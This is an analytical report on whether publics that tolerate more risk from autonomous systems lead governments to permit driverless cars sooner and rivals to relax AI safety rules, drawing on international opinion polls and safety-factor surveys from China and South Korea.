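# National differences in public risk tolerance and competition over AI safety

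## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Autonomous systems are machines that act without a person directing each step. The term covers driverless cars, software agents and some weapons. These systems do useful work but sometimes hurt people. Public risk tolerance is how much harm or uncertainty a country's people will accept in return for the benefits, and it seems to differ between countries. Some officials, investors and writers argue that autonomous systems come into use sooner where the public tolerates more risk, and that rival countries then relax their own safety rules so as not to fall behind.

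The argument has four links:

1. Publics in different countries tolerate different amounts of risk from autonomous systems.
2. Where the public tolerates more, governments give permission sooner or on easier terms.
3. A country that gives permission earlier gains an advantage that lasts.
4. Rival countries respond by lowering their own safety requirements.

Each part of the claim can be false while the others are true. A tolerant public may live under a cautious regulator. A government may permit driverless cars early, yet a foreign company may take the market ten years later. Rivals may cut their safety rules because they fear an advantage that does not exist.

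### Who makes the argument and who disputes it

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, made an early version of the claim in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), using driverless cars as an example. According to *Techno Dystopia*, Zhang's review of the book, Lee reasons that the Chinese government will not "let the perfect be the enemy of the good", so the cars will spread soon, and that a higher acceptance of risk will put China ahead in AI. Lee told an interviewer from the consulting firm McKinsey that the Chinese government is "techno-utilitarian", meaning that it releases a technology and corrects course as problems come up, while Western countries tend to debate privacy, security and bias first.

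In Lee's account, it is officials who tolerate the risk. Zhang, who finds the example disturbing, attributes it to a political system in which officials answer only to their superiors. If that is right, Chinese public opinion may have little to do with the outcome, and the argument loses the premise it starts from. Earlier that year, Quartz (2018) had focused on the public instead. It reported on a survey by TÜV Rheinland, a German technical-services company, and suggested that China might adopt driverless cars before the United States because its people trusted them more, not because its technology was better.

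In the United States the argument has become a warning about American pessimism. "Positive sentiment toward AI is a huge national advantage," wrote the computer scientist Andrew Ng (Ng (2025), in *Why People Don’t Trust AI and What To Do About It*). He argued that people who distrust AI are slow to use it, that local protests can stop projects, as they stopped a Google data centre in Indiana, and that popular anger makes restrictive laws more likely. Only the last reason involves regulation. If distrust slows a country mainly because people don't use AI, its government gains little by loosening the rules.

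David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, linked public mood to law more closely at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026) reports that he contrasted Western attitudes with more optimistic ones elsewhere and feared that a mass of state AI laws could make America lose the race. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that six months later Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, and Sacks again called for a hands-off approach.

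Other American statements base their arguments about AI rules on international rivalry, without mentioning the public. Abiri (2025) collects many of them in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to outrace China "in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

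Abiri, a legal scholar at Peking University, is also among the argument's sharpest critics. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three false premises: that a lead will last, that deregulation speeds up innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a nation more secure. He disputes the first by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems, which shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. That is good evidence about software, which spreads fast, but weaker evidence about driverless cars, because a competitor still has to acquire a fleet, depots and permits. Abiri himself notes that much of the research on the cost of rules concerns environmental law.

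Other scholars on Abiri's reading list, among them Peter Asaro, Paul Scharre and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, question whether "arms race" describes AI development at all. Abiri sets that dispute aside and accepts that governments react to one another. Senator Cruz in effect accepts this too, but he recommends the reaction that Abiri fears.

A person can also think that delay helps rivals and still want rules. Abiri records that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. According to Bove, Amodei said on television in November 2025 that he preferred "responsible and thoughtful regulation" to companies governing themselves.

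### What a public tolerates

Risk perception is how dangerous people believe something is, and risk tolerance is how much danger they will accept to get something they want. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats perception as mainly a matter of judgement, because pilots have to assess both the weather and their own skill correctly. Tolerance depends more on temperament and the goal. Hunter cites a survey in which pilots would take more risk to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village.

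Hunter measured risk perception and risk tolerance among roughly 400 pilots and found them only mildly related. Pilots who saw more risk in a situation tended to tolerate less. Perception also had a small but significant correlation with the hazardous events that pilots reported from their own flying, while tolerance had no significant correlation with them. The pilots were volunteers recruited through a government website and answered as individuals, so the numbers do not transfer to nations. But the distinction still matters, because a country that seems more willing to take risks with AI may instead believe that AI is less dangerous.

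Suppose a city has allowed robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers. A night nurse thinks they crash more often than human drivers. She takes one home at four in the morning anyway, because no buses are running and walking frightens her more. A retired taxi driver has read the crash figures and believes the cars are safer than he was. He votes for the candidate who promises to ban them, because his nephew drives for a living and nobody could tell him who would be legally responsible for a death. A pollster who asked only "Are these cars safe?" would wrongly count the nurse as an opponent of the cars and the retired driver as a supporter.

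Acceptable risk is a narrower idea than tolerable risk, and British safety regulators have distinguished the two for decades. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote for the general public, says that people accept a risk if they will take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they will live with it for the sake of a benefit, are confident that someone is controlling it properly, and still want it reduced where possible. The regulator refuses some risks outright, leaves very small ones alone, and requires the rest to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Tolerance in this sense depends partly on trust in whoever controls the risk, so a scandal could destroy it even if the technology became no more dangerous.

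HSE adds that people demand that risks others impose on them be very low compared with the risks they choose to take. Britons kept using the roads, for example, despite more than 5,000 deaths a year. Robotaxis also put cyclists who never chose to ride in them at risk, so demand from passengers does not establish that a city tolerates the cars.

Researchers can measure tolerance for driverless cars by the required safety factor, which is how many times safer than a human driver the car must be before people accept it. A factor of *k* means that deaths fall by the fraction 1 − 1/*k*, so a factor of 4 means 75% fewer deaths. A lower factor means a more tolerant public. If people in two countries who held the same beliefs about the danger and the benefits also required the same factor, that would count against the idea that publics differ in tolerance. So would a ranking of countries that changed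 whenever a pollster reworded the question.

### From tolerance to permission

Governments permit vehicles in two main ways. Under prior approval, a regulator must authorise a vehicle or service before it operates. Under self-certification, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the rules, and the regulator acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. A public that tolerates more risk might let a government approve vehicles faster or rely more on self-certification.

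However, looser rules and faster permission do not always occur together. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that American regulators were considering whether to drop the steering-wheel requirement for fully driverless vehicles while China was moving a mandatory national safety standard through its approval process. Suppliers thought the changes could speed up commercial service. This is plausible in both countries, because a steering wheel adds little protection in a car that nobody drives, and companies may invest more readily once they know which standard they have to meet.

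Permission is also distinct from deployment speed, which means how soon and at what scale a system enters ordinary use. For driverless cars, the natural measures are rides, vehicles in service and cities served. An early permit does not guarantee fast deployment, since the technology may be poor or the fares too high. Public attitudes can also affect deployment directly. Moody, Bailey and Zhao (2020), in *Public perceptions of autonomous vehicle safety*, hold that perceptions influence the scale and rate of adoption. This claim is about customers, and it could be true even if public opinion had no effect on regulators.

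Testing whether risk tolerance leads regulators to permit robotaxis requires comparing public attitudes with the dates and terms of permits. It would count against the link if services started early in countries where the public is wary, or had yet to start where the public is enthusiastic. Large differences in permits between cities in one country, where attitudes are similar, would suggest that local politics or industrial policy is the stronger cause.

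### Lasting advantage and the reaction of rivals

An advantage lasts if a competitor who starts later cannot catch up, even by learning from the leader's experience. Evidence against a lasting advantage would include late starters who overtook early ones, or an early leader that lost permission because of its accidents.

The reaction of rivals is harder to define, because "race to the bottom" has two meanings. *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability* (Swire, 1996), an article on American environmental law, separates the factual question of whether competition between governments makes rules laxer or stricter from the value question of whether the result is worse. David Vogel thought that competition often made environmental rules stricter. Richard Revesz thought it made them laxer and that this was generally efficient. Swire expected laxer rules and often a bad result, because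 officials cannot measure the effects of a rule well, pollution crosses borders, and the political process tends to protect the environment less than citizens want.

Here a regulatory race to the bottom means that governments weaken rules in response to one another until protection is lower than each would choose alone. Dropping a useless requirement does not count, because it makes the rules laxer without reducing protection.

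Regulatory arbitrage occurs when companies move an activity to a place with lighter rules. This can happen without any government changing its laws, and a race between governments can begin before any company has moved. Swire gives the example of child labour in the United States in the early twentieth century. Reform slowed in the industrial North because of worry that factories would move south, where child labour was still legal. Federal minimum standards, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941, ended the problem.

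Deregulation alone is poor evidence of a race, since governments also cut rules to save money or to please a domestic industry. The evidence has to show that a government weakened protection in response to a rival's move. That causal link would be absent if rivals kept their rules and responded with subsidies, or copied the leader's stricter standard. Theorists also study such races with race models, which are mathematical games in which competitors can give up safety for a better chance of being first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model in which regulation helps under some conditions and does harm under others.

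### Why driverless cars supply most of the evidence

A driverless car drives itself within set conditions with no human ready to take over. Driver assistance steers or brakes for a human who must supervise it throughout. Advertising blurs the two, and Chinese critics have accused carmakers of using the phrase "intelligent driving" to pass off driver assistance as driverless technology. A draft amendment to China's traffic law, which had its first reading on 25 August 2026, would set a legal boundary between them. According to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026), the manufacturer or importer would be responsible if a car broke a traffic rule while its autonomous function was on, and would have to produce evidence if it claimed that the function was not to blame. A car in driver-assistance mode would count as a conventional vehicle. So would an autonomous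 car whose function is off, according to *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (Cui, 2026). The same car could therefore change legal category during a journey, and Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on the provisions, told Sixth Tone that the draft does not settle who is liable during the handover.

The distinction between driver assistance and driverless cars matters for evidence as well as for blame. Trusting a lane-keeping system does not mean accepting driverless cars on the road, and the public reaction to a crash under driver assistance is weak evidence of how people react when a driverless car kills someone.

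Driverless cars are the best-measured case available. Several countries have them in ordinary traffic, there are records of permits, rides and accidents, and human drivers provide a baseline for safety. The harm is also local, because a crash injures people in the city that allowed the car, so roughly the same public tolerates the risk and bears it.

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, break that connection. A company can train a model in one country and a user can do damage with it in another. Abiri lists cyberattacks and mass disinformation among the near-term dangers, and help with biological weapons as a later one. A country that tolerates more risk then accepts it on behalf of people elsewhere who had no say, much as a state with lax rules once sent its pollution downwind. Stricter countries get less protection from their own rules, so they have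 less reason to keep them unilaterally and more reason to seek an agreement. Frontier models also lack a single benchmark, like the human driver, against which the public could ask for two or four times the safety.

The comparison with cars is even weaker for autonomous weapons. Armed forces keep much of their use secret, so outsiders seldom have a permit date, a count of uses or a full account of a failure. Much of the harm falls on foreigners, so the public at home can tolerate it while bearing little of it. A government's willingness to keep its car-safety rules at the risk of losing an industry is also weak evidence of what it would do if it feared losing a war.

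## What international surveys show about public attitudes to AI risk

The argument that risk-tolerant countries will pull ahead in AI assumes that publics differ in how much risk they accept. International polls mostly ask how people feel about AI, and the answers differ widely between countries. But these answers can reflect the danger people see in AI, the benefits they expect or the way they fill in questionnaires, as well as the risk they would accept.

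### Excitement and nervousness in 32 countries

The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries for its yearly AI Monitor between 20 March and 3 April 2026. Respondents said separately whether products and services that use AI excite them and whether they make them nervous. The last column below shows the difference between the two shares.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Difference (points) |
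|---|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 40% | +43 |
| India | 79% | 63% | +16 |
| Thailand | 77% | 61% | +16 |
| Japan | 47% | 31% | +16 |
| Singapore | 61% | 58% | +3 |
| Australia | 36% | 67% | −31 |
| United States | 33% | 64% | −31 |
| Canada | 26% | 67% | −41 |

People can be both excited and nervous about AI, or neither. In India the shares reporting each feeling add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents must have agreed with both statements. In Japan they add up to 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither. India would rank far above Japan in readiness for AI if judged by excitement alone, and far below it if judged by nervousness alone, even though the difference between the two shares is the same in both countries.

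The contrast between China and the English-speaking countries is more robust because China is more favourable on both questions. Chinese respondents were 50 percentage points more likely than Americans to be excited about AI and 24 points less likely to be nervous about it. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that attitudes in the United States are similar to those in Canada, Australia and Great Britain, and that Americans were the most likely of all respondents to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

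### Where other surveys agree and disagree

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. Those more excited outnumbered those more concerned only in South Korea and Israel. Pew did not survey China, the country that matters most to the argument.

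Results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ipsos found 76% of Indonesians excited about AI, while Pew, a year earlier, found 14% mainly excited and 32% mainly concerned. The two pollsters agree much better on the gap between excitement and concern. In Pew's data, the share mainly excited minus the share mainly concerned is −40 points in the United States, −36 in both Canada and Australia, −12 in Japan and −3 in India. By this measure, the English-speaking countries are again the wariest, and India and Japan are only nine points apart, compared with 32 points on excitement in the Ipsos poll.

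In September 2026, Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries, five days apart. Pew's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) emphasized pessimism about jobs, while Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries. Both findings can be true, because a person can enjoy using AI and still expect it to destroy jobs. In South Korea, Ipsos found that 74% were excited about AI, but only 14% thought it would improve the job market and 55% thought it would make it worse. Pew and Gallup also agree on where people worry most, with Pew finding concern especially widespread in high-income countries and Gallup finding high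 levels of worry in Western ones.

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, more than any of these pollsters covered, between November 2024 and January 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a Stanford University institute's yearly collection of AI data, summarises the answers about work. More than 80% of respondents in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, and similar shares trusted it. In most North American and European countries about half used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

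Trust in government varies just as widely. In Ipsos data from 2025 reported by Stanford HAI, an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Singapore was highest at 81%, followed by Indonesia at 76%, while India was at 65%. The United States was lowest at 31%, just below Japan at 32%. The comparison does not include China, so it is unclear from these data whether Chinese enthusiasm rests on confidence in the state.

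Pew found higher trust in some of the same countries. In its survey, 89% of Indians and 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Americans were divided by party, with 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners expressing trust, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. An attitude that depends on who holds the White House could reverse at the next election, so it is unlikely to be a lasting national trait.

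Support for AI rules is also found in countries that are enthusiastic about AI. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents thought companies should have to disclose their use of AI, and Stanford HAI notes that this view was common to all 30 countries. In a separate poll, Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. Most countries leaned towards innovation, but India, one of the countries most excited about AI, was among the few that leaned towards regulation.

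### Why publics differ

Pollsters most often cite income to explain differences between countries. The Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which uses Pew's 2025 data, calls richer countries "consistently more pessimistic". *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were also more likely to expect job losses. This may be because these countries have more office work for AI to take over. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 poll in which fear for white-collar and entry-level jobs was especially acute in advanced economies.

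People in richer countries are not consistently more concerned about AI. In Pew's figures, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned, nearly as many as in the United States, compared with 29% in Germany, 28% in Japan and 16% in South Korea, all much richer than Brazil.

Income growth may matter more than income. People who have seen new technology arrive together with rising wages have reason to expect the same from AI. This explanation would fit China and India, where 77% and 65% of respondents, respectively, told Ipsos that more use of AI would improve the economy. It would also fit South Korea, which became rich within living memory. Brazil's slow growth would help explain public concern about AI there. However, these are a few cases chosen after the fact, and a proper test would compare growth rates with attitudes across all the countries surveyed.

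Political systems offer another explanation. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, took the national averages from the KPMG and Melbourne survey and compared them with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on matters such as elections, civil liberties and the functioning of government. They looked at three attitudes: how far people accept the use of AI, how trustworthy they think it is, and how willing they are to rely on it and share information with it. For each attitude they estimated an equation of this form:

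*A* = *a* + *b* × *D* + (controls) + *error*

Here *A* is a country's average attitude, on a scale the paper gives as 1 to 7, and *D* is its democracy score. The coefficient *b* is the change in attitude associated with a one-point increase in the democracy score. The demographic controls are the share of women, average age, four measures of education and GDP per person. The AI literacy controls are people's knowledge of AI, their own rating of their skill with it and the share who have had training.

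| Attitude | Democracy alone | With demographics | With AI literacy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.034 | −0.046 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 | −0.068 |
| Trust | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.051 | −0.044 |

Every coefficient is negative, so people in more democratic countries are less favourable to AI. But the controls shrink the raw relationship by about 60% to 75%, and the relationship with trust is no longer statistically significant. With all controls, a country five points higher on the democracy scale, which is the difference between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, would score roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in attitude. That is a modest effect for such a large difference in democracy.

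Kiss and Rosa-García also examined the gap in attitudes between emerging and advanced economies. The gap shrank by 35 to 40% when they added the democracy score to an equation that contained only this distinction. Some of the apparent optimism in poorer countries may therefore be associated with weaker democracy rather than lower income. When they also added the other controls, the gap became small or insignificant.

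They suggest three mechanisms. People who live with opaque government decisions may get used to them and demand fewer explanations from a machine. People brought up to defer to authority may accept what the authorities introduce. People also generally tend to justify the institutions they live under. The study did not directly measure habituation or deference, so these remain conjectures.

The study's greatest weakness is its small number of countries. The full equation has twelve coefficients, counting the constant, estimated from only 47 countries, or about four for each coefficient. Rich countries also tend to be democratic, old and well educated, so the effects of these traits are hard to separate. Kiss and Rosa-García warn about the small sample and describe their results as correlations. They did find the same pattern when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates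 and Egypt, when they used other democracy indices, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the boom in AI. This makes it unlikely that a few extreme cases produced the result or that AI had changed the political systems first. Some unmeasured difference between democracies and other countries could still explain it.

Ipsos attributes American pessimism about AI to distrust of institutions. It argues that AI rests on "weak social pillars" in a country where many people believe the economy is rigged for the rich and powerful. Other research supports a link between trust and attitudes to AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, Rice and Wu (2025) analysed a Pew telephone survey of 32,330 adults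 in 20 economies from the winter of 2019–20. They found that people with more trust in institutions were more likely to call AI good for society, though the effect was small. Japan fits Ipsos's explanation poorly, because Japanese people trust their government to regulate AI hardly more than Americans do, yet the share who are nervous about AI is less than half as large.

Within a country, people who have heard more about AI seem to be keener on it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025), a chapter of Pew's report, found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Between countries the pattern tends to reverse. People in richer countries have heard more about AI and are, on average, more worried. Nor does greater awareness seem to have made Americans keener over time. The share of Americans who had heard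 a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and the Pew Research Center found that the share who expect it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Perhaps people who already like AI are more likely to seek out news about it, in which case informing a sceptical public would not necessarily win it over.

Cultural explanations usually contrast an individualist West, protective of privacy and autonomy, with a more collectivist East. Kiss and Rosa-García added an index of individualism to their equations and found little sign that it mattered. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) cite a survey of 20 countries in which age, sex and education explained attitudes better than culture did. Age alone could account for some of the national differences, because emerging economies tend to have younger populations. Pew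 found that 59% of people aged 50 and over in Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35, a wider gap than it found between any two countries.

Across the 20 economies Rice and Wu studied, the share of people who thought AI was good for society ranged from 43% to 85%, yet the economy in which a person lived explained only 5 to 7% of the variation between individuals. Both findings can hold because people within each country disagree so much. A 40-point gap between national averages may matter to a government that watches the polls, but it doesn't justify describing a whole people as bold or timid.

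### Whether the questions measure risk tolerance

Online panels miss people without internet access, which in poorer countries excludes much of the rural and poor population. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerians in the KPMG and Melbourne survey were more urban and more educated than Nigerians in general. KPMG and Melbourne report that the differences between countries persist after controlling for age and education, but such controls cannot show how people who had no chance to take part would have answered.

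India shows how large the problem may be. When Pew interviewed Indians in person, only 46% said they had heard even a little about AI. In the Ipsos poll a year later, 79% of Indians were excited about it, and in the KPMG and Melbourne survey, more than 80% of Indian employees regularly used it at work. These results are hard to reconcile unless the pollsters reached very different people. Stanford HAI also points out that wider measures of AI use rise with national income, the opposite of the pattern among the employees surveyed online. People who are online almost constantly tend to be more excited about AI, so panels of internet users probably exaggerate the enthusiasm of poorer countries.

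In-person interviews have a different weakness, which is that low concern can reflect unfamiliarity with AI rather than tolerance of its risks. Only 19% of Indians told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, which puts India among the least worried countries. But 39% were equally concerned and excited, 16% were mainly excited, and about a quarter gave no answer, some of whom may never have heard of AI.

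National differences in how people answer survey questions can also be mistaken for differences in attitude. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and others prefer the middle of a scale. If these habits are more common in some countries than in others, they will distort any ranking based on a single statement. This may have happened in the Ipsos survey, where Indians and Thais readily agreed both that AI excites them and that it makes them nervous, while the Japanese hesitated to agree with either. In Pew's survey, 55% of Japanese respondents chose the middle option.

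If a habit of agreeing raises both shares by the same amount, subtracting one from the other removes its effect. That may be why India, Thailand and Japan all have a difference of 16 points, although real mixed feelings could produce the same figures. But a habit that raises both shares equally cannot explain why China is at +43 and the United States at −31.

The habit of favouring the high end of every scale may also have inflated some of the results on AI literacy. People with this habit may give high ratings both to their own skill with AI and to AI itself. In Kiss and Rosa-García's equation, democracy alone explains 49% of the variation in acceptance between countries, and adding AI literacy raises this to 88%. Some of that increase could come from how people use scales rather than what they know.

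For China, the more serious doubt is whether people answer freely. The Chinese government has made AI a national priority, and citizens who suspect that the authorities could trace their answers have a reason to sound positive. This would make acceptance look higher in less democratic countries, which is the pattern Kiss and Rosa-García found. The pattern persisted without the four countries mentioned above, so guarded answers there cannot fully explain it, but they could still distort China's own figures. Brauner and colleagues also suggest that favourable coverage in state-controlled media may make Chinese people see more benefit in AI. In that case the answers would be sincere, but the government would have helped shape the opinions that are supposed to explain its policy.

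Researchers can get around guarded answers with a list experiment. They give half of the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added, such as "AI makes me nervous". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on any one statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts is an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive statement. If this estimate were far above the 40% of Chinese respondents who told Ipsos that AI makes them nervous, fear of the authorities would be a likely reason for the gap.

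The survey questions don't specify a harm, which is a more basic problem than dishonest answers or an imperfect sample. An American who is nervous about AI may be thinking of a lost job, a faked video or a machine that escapes control, and only some of these have to do with the safety rules that rival governments might relax. The questions also leave out how likely the harm is and what people would get in exchange. The rapid changes in some countries also suggest that pollsters are measuring a mood. In India, the share of people who said that AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and a population's willingness to accept danger probably doesn't change that much in a year.

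The question about trust in government comes closer to measuring tolerance as British safety regulators define it, which depends on confidence in whoever controls the risk. By that definition, Americans would seem unlikely to tolerate much risk from AI, and Singaporeans more likely to. But confidence in the regulator is only one condition for tolerance, and people may trust their government because they expect it to keep dangerous systems out.

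Ipsos also asked people whether they use AI tools even though they do not always trust them. In China 79% said they did, compared with 76% in Indonesia, 72% in Malaysia and 52% in Australia. Using AI despite some distrust is closer to risk tolerance than excitement about AI is, because users accept a known flaw in return for a benefit. The ranking is therefore some evidence that people in China tolerate more risk. However, the flaw is usually a wrong answer, users choose to take the risk themselves, and the percentages also depend on how many people use AI at all. They are weak evidence of whether people would accept a danger imposed by others.

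Separating risk tolerance from risk perception requires knowing how heavily people weigh risk against benefit. Brauner and colleagues tried to measure this in Germany and China. Each participant saw 15 short descriptions of what AI might do in the next decade, drawn at random from a set of 71, and rated each for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers then estimated how strongly the risk and benefit ratings predicted the value rating. The weights were 0.715 for benefit and −0.337 for risk among German participants, compared with 0.484 and −0.463 among Chinese participants.

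The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI, as in the larger polls, but perceived risk had more effect on their judgement. To offset one extra unit of perceived risk, a scenario needed about half a unit of extra benefit in the German sample (0.337 ÷ 0.715) and almost a whole unit in the Chinese one (0.463 ÷ 0.484). This suggests that the Chinese like AI more because they see more benefit in it, and that they are less willing than the Germans to accept risk in exchange for benefit. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 52 people in Germany and 60 in China whom the researchers chose because they were easy to reach. But it counts against the claim that China's public is unusually tolerant of risk. The large polls can't refute it, because none of them included a question about whether people would accept a stated harm in exchange for a stated benefit, as researchers have asked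 about driverless cars.

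## How safe people require a driverless car to be

With driverless cars, researchers can ask about a definite harm. They ask respondents whether it would be acceptable for one person in every 10,000 to die in road crashes each year. They then repeat the question with higher and lower death rates to work out the rate that half the respondents would accept.

### From answers to a safety factor

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) introduced this method for driverless cars with a survey of 499 people in Tianjin, China. About half the respondents, chosen at random, considered traffic with human drivers, and the rest considered a future in which cars drive themselves. Each person rated death rates between one in 1,000 people a year and one in 10 million as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The last two answers counted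 as acceptance.

Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent. The share falls in roughly a straight line if the death rate is on a logarithmic scale:

*P* = *a* − *b* × log *r*

Here *P* is the share of respondents who accept the death rate *r*, and the researchers estimate *a* and *b* separately for human drivers and for driverless cars. Setting *P* to one half and solving for *r* gives the highest death rate that half the group accepts. The required safety factor is then

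*k* = human death rate ÷ highest accepted driverless death rate

A factor of 1 means no reduction in deaths, and each further step prevents fewer additional deaths than the last. For every 100 people human drivers would kill, moving from a factor of 1 to 2 saves 50, while moving from 4 to 5 saves 5, raising the reduction from 75% to 80%.

In Tianjin, survey respondents required driverless cars to be about 4 to 5 times as safe as human-driven ones. No respondent compared the two kinds of car, so the result is unlikely to come from a feeling that machines should meet a higher standard. But the method measures what British safety regulators call acceptable risk, rather than tolerable risk. A person who finds a death rate "hard to accept" may still tolerate it for the sake of a lift home, but the researchers count that answer as a refusal.

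Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?* reports the researchers' proposal that driverless cars be four to five times as safe as current traffic for the risk to be tolerable, and 100 times as safe for it to be broadly acceptable. The higher standard would make them about as safe as trains and airliners. The researchers surveyed a convenience sample (people who were easy to reach), and in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, they called their results "not conclusive".

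### The same questions in South Korea

In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 549 South Koreans the questions and compared their answers with those from Tianjin. Interviewers approached the South Koreans in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls. The death rates below are per million people per year.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual road deaths | 85 | 188 |
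| Deaths from human drivers that half accept | 10 | 2.1 |
| Deaths from driverless cars that half accept | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Accepted human rate ÷ accepted driverless rate | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Actual human rate ÷ accepted driverless rate | 38 | 376 |

The factor depends heavily on which human death rate is used. The familiar figure of 4 to 5 is the death rate respondents would accept from human drivers divided by the rate they would accept from driverless cars. Using the actual death rate from human driving instead gives 38 for South Korea and 376 for China, because respondents also said that human driving is far too dangerous. Half of the Chinese sample would accept human drivers only if they killed about a ninetieth as many people as they do now. Chinese people use the roads every day anyway, so 376 is a poor guide to the level of risk at which they would refuse to ride in a robotaxi. Comparing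 the two stated limits removes this general strictness, provided that it affects both answers equally.

The Korean and Chinese factors for deaths are nearly the same, but the Koreans accepted more than four times as many driverless deaths per million people as the Chinese did. Convenience samples can't establish a national difference, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle with very small numbers. The Chinese were more lenient about injuries, with an average factor of 2.4 against the Koreans' 4.0. For deaths, however, neither way of calculating the factor suggests that the Chinese are unusually willing to accept risk.

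A separate experiment tested the factor by telling 120 young Koreans about a driverless taxi five times as safe as the average human driver and asking them to rate, from 1 to 10, how acceptable the risks of a trip would be. The average was 4.61, almost the same as the 4.62 that an earlier group had given an ordinary taxi. This fits a factor of 5 but doesn't rule out a lower one. A driverless taxi only as safe as a human driver had scored 4.01, not far below the ordinary taxi's score, and the researchers did not test one that was two or three times as safe.

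### Why enthusiastic people can set strict limits

The Tianjin result seems inconsistent with polls in which Chinese respondents are among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. Timing may explain part of the discrepancy, since the Tianjin survey took place before driverless taxis carried paying passengers in China, while the Ipsos poll dates from 2026. The people surveyed in one city may also differ from those on a national online panel.

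The two results can also both be right, because someone who tolerates less risk can still be more enthusiastic about driverless cars. A person who demands that the cars be five times as safe as human drivers may welcome them because he expects them to be ten times as safe. Another might settle for twice as safe but oppose the cars because he thinks they are worse than human drivers. If many Chinese people resemble the first person, their support depends on the cars turning out to be very safe.

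Chinese enthusiasm also seems to weaken when there is no human driver. *A Comparative Study on the Acceptance of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025), which compares China with Europe, cites 2021 data from the market researcher J.D. Power. Only 4% of Chinese consumers completely distrusted autonomous driving, but just 9% accepted that services such as robotaxis should completely replace human driving. The study attributes much of the trust to experience with driver assistance, which was present in 42.4% of new cars sold in China in the first half of 2023. It finds Europeans more cautious and more concerned with legal liability and privacy. That difference concerns willingness to adopt the technology, and Europeans could plausibly require the same safety factor but also want to know who pays after a crash.

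### Dangerous roads and national attitudes

The widest comparison of beliefs about driverless car safety, published by Moody and colleagues in 2020, covers 33,958 people in 51 countries. They found that people in developed countries with many cars and few road deaths knew more about driverless cars but were more pessimistic about their current and future safety. People in developing countries with more dangerous roads expected the cars to become safe enough for them to use sooner. Young men were more optimistic than others.

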